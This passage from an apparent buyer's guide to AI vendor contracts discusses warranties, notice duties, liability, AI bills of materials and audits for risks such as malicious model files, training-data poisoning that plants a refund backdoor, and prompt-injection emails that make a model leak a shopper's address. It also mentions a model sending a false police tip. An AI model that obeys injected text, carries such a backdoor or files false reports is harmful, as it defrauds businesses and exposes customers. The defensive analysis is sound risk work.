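The choice of remedies matters because a vendor may be unable to repair weights in a month. Damage from poisoned data often requires retraining rather than a patch, according to *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a note by the English law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. The vendor could meanwhile return the retailer to an earlier version or add a filter. The retailer can check this promise by comparing the date of the notice with the vendor's records. The promise is weak because the deadline starts only when the vendor finds a flaw, so a vendor that doesn't look for flaws never has to report any. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false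 tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and a three-day deadline would not have started until then. Schedule B should therefore also describe how the vendor monitors the model after release.

The last promise concerns changes:

> We will give you 30 days' notice before changing the model or its safeguards, except for urgent security fixes, which we will tell you about the same day.

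The clause mentions safeguards because they can matter as much as the weights. In Anthropic's browsing test, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without the filters around it, and none succeeded with them. To check the promise, the retailer could send the model the same few hundred test emails every week. Answers vary a little between runs, but a sudden jump in approved refunds would be a reason to ask the vendor what had changed.

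The US government has asked for similar notice. The June draft of the purchasing agency's AI clause would have required contractors to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakened safety or performance, and immediate notice of emergency changes, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked the agency to revise the reporting and change-notice requirements. The final clause still covers notice of model changes, according to The Legal 500.

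### What buyers' lawyers ask for

Lawyers who write template contracts for buyers disagree about how much to demand. The strictest wording is in *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, which Lutz, Rubin and colleagues wrote in coordination with an American Bar Association task force. Under its clause, the vendor warrants that neither the AI system nor its output will contain any viruses, disabling code or malicious software, and that no use of either will damage the buyer's data, systems or other property.

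Other clauses in the addendum go further. The vendor warrants that its system will never cause harm, which is defined to include economic loss, and accepts liability even for the "unpredictable behavior" of its algorithms. One wrong reply from a model would breach the contract if it caused economic loss. The indemnity is narrower and isn't triggered by a broken no-virus promise, so the buyer would have to claim under the general liability clause. Few vendors are likely to sign the addendum as written, but it gives the buyer a high starting point for negotiation.

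National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends that a vendor warrant that its tool "does not contain any known vulnerabilities", including viruses and malicious code. The word "known" makes this weaker than an ordinary no-virus warranty, but a vendor could sign it truthfully only if "known vulnerabilities" excluded prompt injection. The same sentence also includes a warranty that use of the tool "is secure", without that qualifier. A vendor that removed the absolute no-virus promise but left in "is secure" would have accepted a broader promise.

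The Intellectual Property Owners Association published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, in July 2026. Its nine contributors include lawyers at Caterpillar, Capital One and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The toolkit's opening positions favour the customer but do not include a malicious-code warranty. Under the proposed terms, the vendor warrants that it runs a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect against several risks, including prompt injection and the leaking of one customer's data to another. The list does not include poisoned training data.

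The most natural place for a warranty would be the toolkit's section on models that run on the customer's own computers, because there the customer receives files. That section grants a licence but contains no promise about what is in the files. The notes beside it suggest escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the model in case the vendor goes bankrupt. Elsewhere in the toolkit, the vendor must run anti-malware tools, but only on systems that handle the customer's data. The toolkit's clauses are meant to go into a larger agreement, which may include an ordinary no-virus warranty, so a buyer using the toolkit should check that agreement.

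Bridge and colleagues are much stricter about copyright. The vendor warrants, with no knowledge qualifier, that its training data, model and output do not infringe anyone's rights, and the general liability cap does not apply to its indemnity. Even lawyers writing for buyers have apparently accepted the division in vendors' standard terms, which promise firmly on copyright but only reasonable effort on security. They expect vendors to resist the security clause by substituting "commercially reasonable efforts" or refusing any commitment that mentions prompt injection.

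Their other security terms are similar to the narrower promises above but set shorter deadlines. The vendor must report an actual or suspected incident within 24 hours of discovery, with a fallback of 72 hours from confirmation. Since the definition of an incident includes prompt injection attacks, a vendor might have to report every attempt it noticed, and a popular email product could face thousands a day. Limiting the duty to successful attacks would give the retailer fewer and more useful warnings.

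Customers may also keep using a particular version of the model for at least 12 months, and the vendor must give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. This protects a retailer that has tested one version carefully. But the vendor may not alter that version in ways that materially affect the customer's use, and the draft has no exception for security fixes, which the vendor would need if somebody found a backdoor.

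The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper recommends "data integrity warranties" against poisoning, along with audit rights and an explicit allocation of liability. An absolute warranty that no one has poisoned the training data would have the same difficulty as a promise that the model has no backdoor, but a vendor could keep a warranty that it followed a stated screening method. Reed Smith, another law firm, suggests asking for penetration tests and for access controls on the staff who supervise the model, which would make tampering by an employee harder.

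### Three cases

The table shows how the six promises and two of the buyers' contracts would apply to three incidents if the vendor had been honest and had done the work it described.

| Incident | Which of the six promises the vendor has broken | Who pays under the six promises | Who pays under Lutz and colleagues' terms | Who pays under Bridge and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model file runs malicious code | The promise about files | Vendor, up to the cap | Vendor | Unclear, because no clause covers the files |
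| Poisoned data that nobody noticed creates a refund backdoor | None, unless the vendor learns of it and misses a deadline | Retailer, until the deadline passes | Vendor | Retailer, unless the security programme was not reasonably designed |
| A customer's email hijacks the model | None, if the vendor disclosed the weakness | Retailer | Vendor | Retailer, unless the vendor lacked the required defences |

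In the first incident, the retailer's engineer loads a model whose files contain a program that steals passwords. Rebuilding the affected systems costs $150,000. The vendor has broken its promise about the files, however careful it was, but its liability is capped at one year's fees, so it owes only $60,000. The National Law Review article suggests a "supercap", a higher limit for particular kinds of harm. A supercap of three times the annual fees would be $180,000, so the vendor would pay the full $150,000. If the retailer had downloaded someone else's converted copy, the hashes would not match the signed release and the vendor would owe nothing.

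In the second case, a stranger has planted the refund backdoor in the model through web pages, and a fraudster takes $1,000 a day from the retailer. On day 100, the vendor confirms the backdoor after a report from another customer, so it must tell the retailer by day 103. It doesn't tell the retailer until day 133, and the retailer stops the refunds at once. The retailer bears the first $103,000, and the vendor owes it $30,000 for the 30-day delay.

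This is the least satisfactory result of the three, because the retailer did nothing wrong and had no means of finding the backdoor. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* recommends putting each risk on the party best placed to control it. The firm is writing about software and reports that vendors produce with AI, but the principle also fits the model itself. The vendor chose the training data, so the loss should arguably fall on the vendor even though it broke none of the six promises. One more sentence would do that:

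> If anyone finds a backdoor in the model, no matter who put it there, we will repay your direct losses from it, up to one year's fees.

A vendor can keep this promise because it commits the vendor to pay money and makes no claim about the weights. The retailer would recover $60,000 of its loss without proving fault or intent. At the invented odds of one shared flaw in a hundred years, the promise would cost the vendor about 1% of its fees on average. A vendor worried that the true odds are higher could also cap its total payout across all customers, although each customer would then get less if the flaw affected everyone.

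In the third incident, a fraudster's email causes the model to reply with another shopper's address, and the shopper sues. The vendor had disclosed how often such attacks succeed, so it has kept its promises, and the retailer chose which records the model could read. Bridge and colleagues' terms require the vendor to have defences against prompt injection, but if those defences fail, the retailer pays. The retailer may also have to cover the vendor, because the customer indemnifies the vendor against outsiders' claims arising from the customer's "Inputs". The fraudster's email is an input because the retailer submitted it to the model. A buyer using this toolkit should exclude text written by outsiders from the indemnity.

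### Inventories, records and audits

The retailer can enforce these promises only if somebody has kept the evidence. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and security teams use it to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a version for AI. The group suggests recording a hash of each model, the earlier model it came from, the software it depends on, its security controls and where to look up its known vulnerabilities. For each dataset, it suggests recording a hash, the sources, the collection method and any filtering or labelling. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations to request a bill of materials when they buy software, including AI software and hosted services.

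Once somebody had identified the poisoned web pages, a vendor with a good inventory could look up which datasets included them and which models it had trained on them, and warn the right customers the same day. But the inventory would not show which pages were poisoned, and the G7 group warns that an inventory needs to work with tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group's list is also voluntary, and an author can mark missing details, such as a model's version or hash, as unknown. A contract should therefore state which entries the vendor must fill in.

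Model provenance is the history of a model and its data, including who changed them and what tests they passed. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), written for manufacturers, gives the example of an inspection tool that starts missing defects after an update. Without records, the manufacturer could not tell whether the cause was poisoned data, a tampered file or an ordinary decline in performance. The firm recommends that vendors warrant that their AI-BOMs are materially accurate and complete, and that they update them whenever they retrain the model or change important datasets. A vendor that will not show customers its data sources could show them to an independent reviewer or put the records in escrow.

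The contract should also require the vendor to keep the weights of every version it has served. The vendor may have withdrawn a hosted model by the time the retailer notices the false refunds. Without the old weights, no expert could test the retailer's claim that the phrase triggered the refunds.

Foley & Lardner warns that a vendor's own attestation may not be enough for serious litigation or a forensic investigation. Bridge and colleagues allow the customer one audit a year, with more after an incident. They note that vendors usually prefer to provide a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls, but that these reports may not cover risks specific to AI. An auditor could still confirm that the vendor screened its data as described, met its reporting deadlines and restricted access to the weights.

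Logs matter most when an email hijacks the model. According to MeriTalk, the US government's final clause requires a summary of the intermediate steps a system records, such as retrieving documents. It also requires an audit trail that administrators can download. A retailer with the same right could see which email the model read just before it looked up the shopper's address. The retailer could then show what happened without explaining the model's reasoning.

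### What the buyer still has to do

The retailer's own precautions, chiefly limits on what the model can access, matter more than any of these clauses. Its engineer should first open any new model on an isolated computer with no stored passwords and no internet connection. A program hidden in the files could still run there, but it would have nothing to steal and no way to send anything out.

To guard against emails that try to hijack the model, ordinary software should identify the customer, fetch that customer's orders and pass only those orders to the model. Anyone can forge an email's sender address, so the software should identify customers by a login or a code sent to their phone.

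The retailer should also test the model before relying on it. The National Law Review article recommends a trial on safe data, a right for the customer to test the system by attacking it, and agreed conditions for going live. It also recommends that customers review the risks at least once a year and after any major change to the model. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends that a person review the model's output before any decision with serious consequences.

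If the contract requires staff to review the model's replies, the retailer should keep a record of those reviews. Morgan Lewis suggests excluding the vendor's liability when the customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard causes a loss. A customer's carelessness does not normally defeat a warranty claim, but such a clause would change that.

Refund limits work against a backdoor that nobody has found, but the retailer needs a daily total as well as a limit on each refund. Suppose the software lets the model approve refunds of up to $50 each and $500 a day, and sends everything else to a member of staff, who also reviews the model's approvals every Monday. A fraudster who knew the secret phrase could take at most $3,500 between reviews, compared with the $103,000 the retailer lost in the example. Some honest customers would wait longer for their money, and staff would have more emails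 to read. But the largest likely loss would be far below the vendor's liability cap, and the retailer would not have to prove where the backdoor came from.
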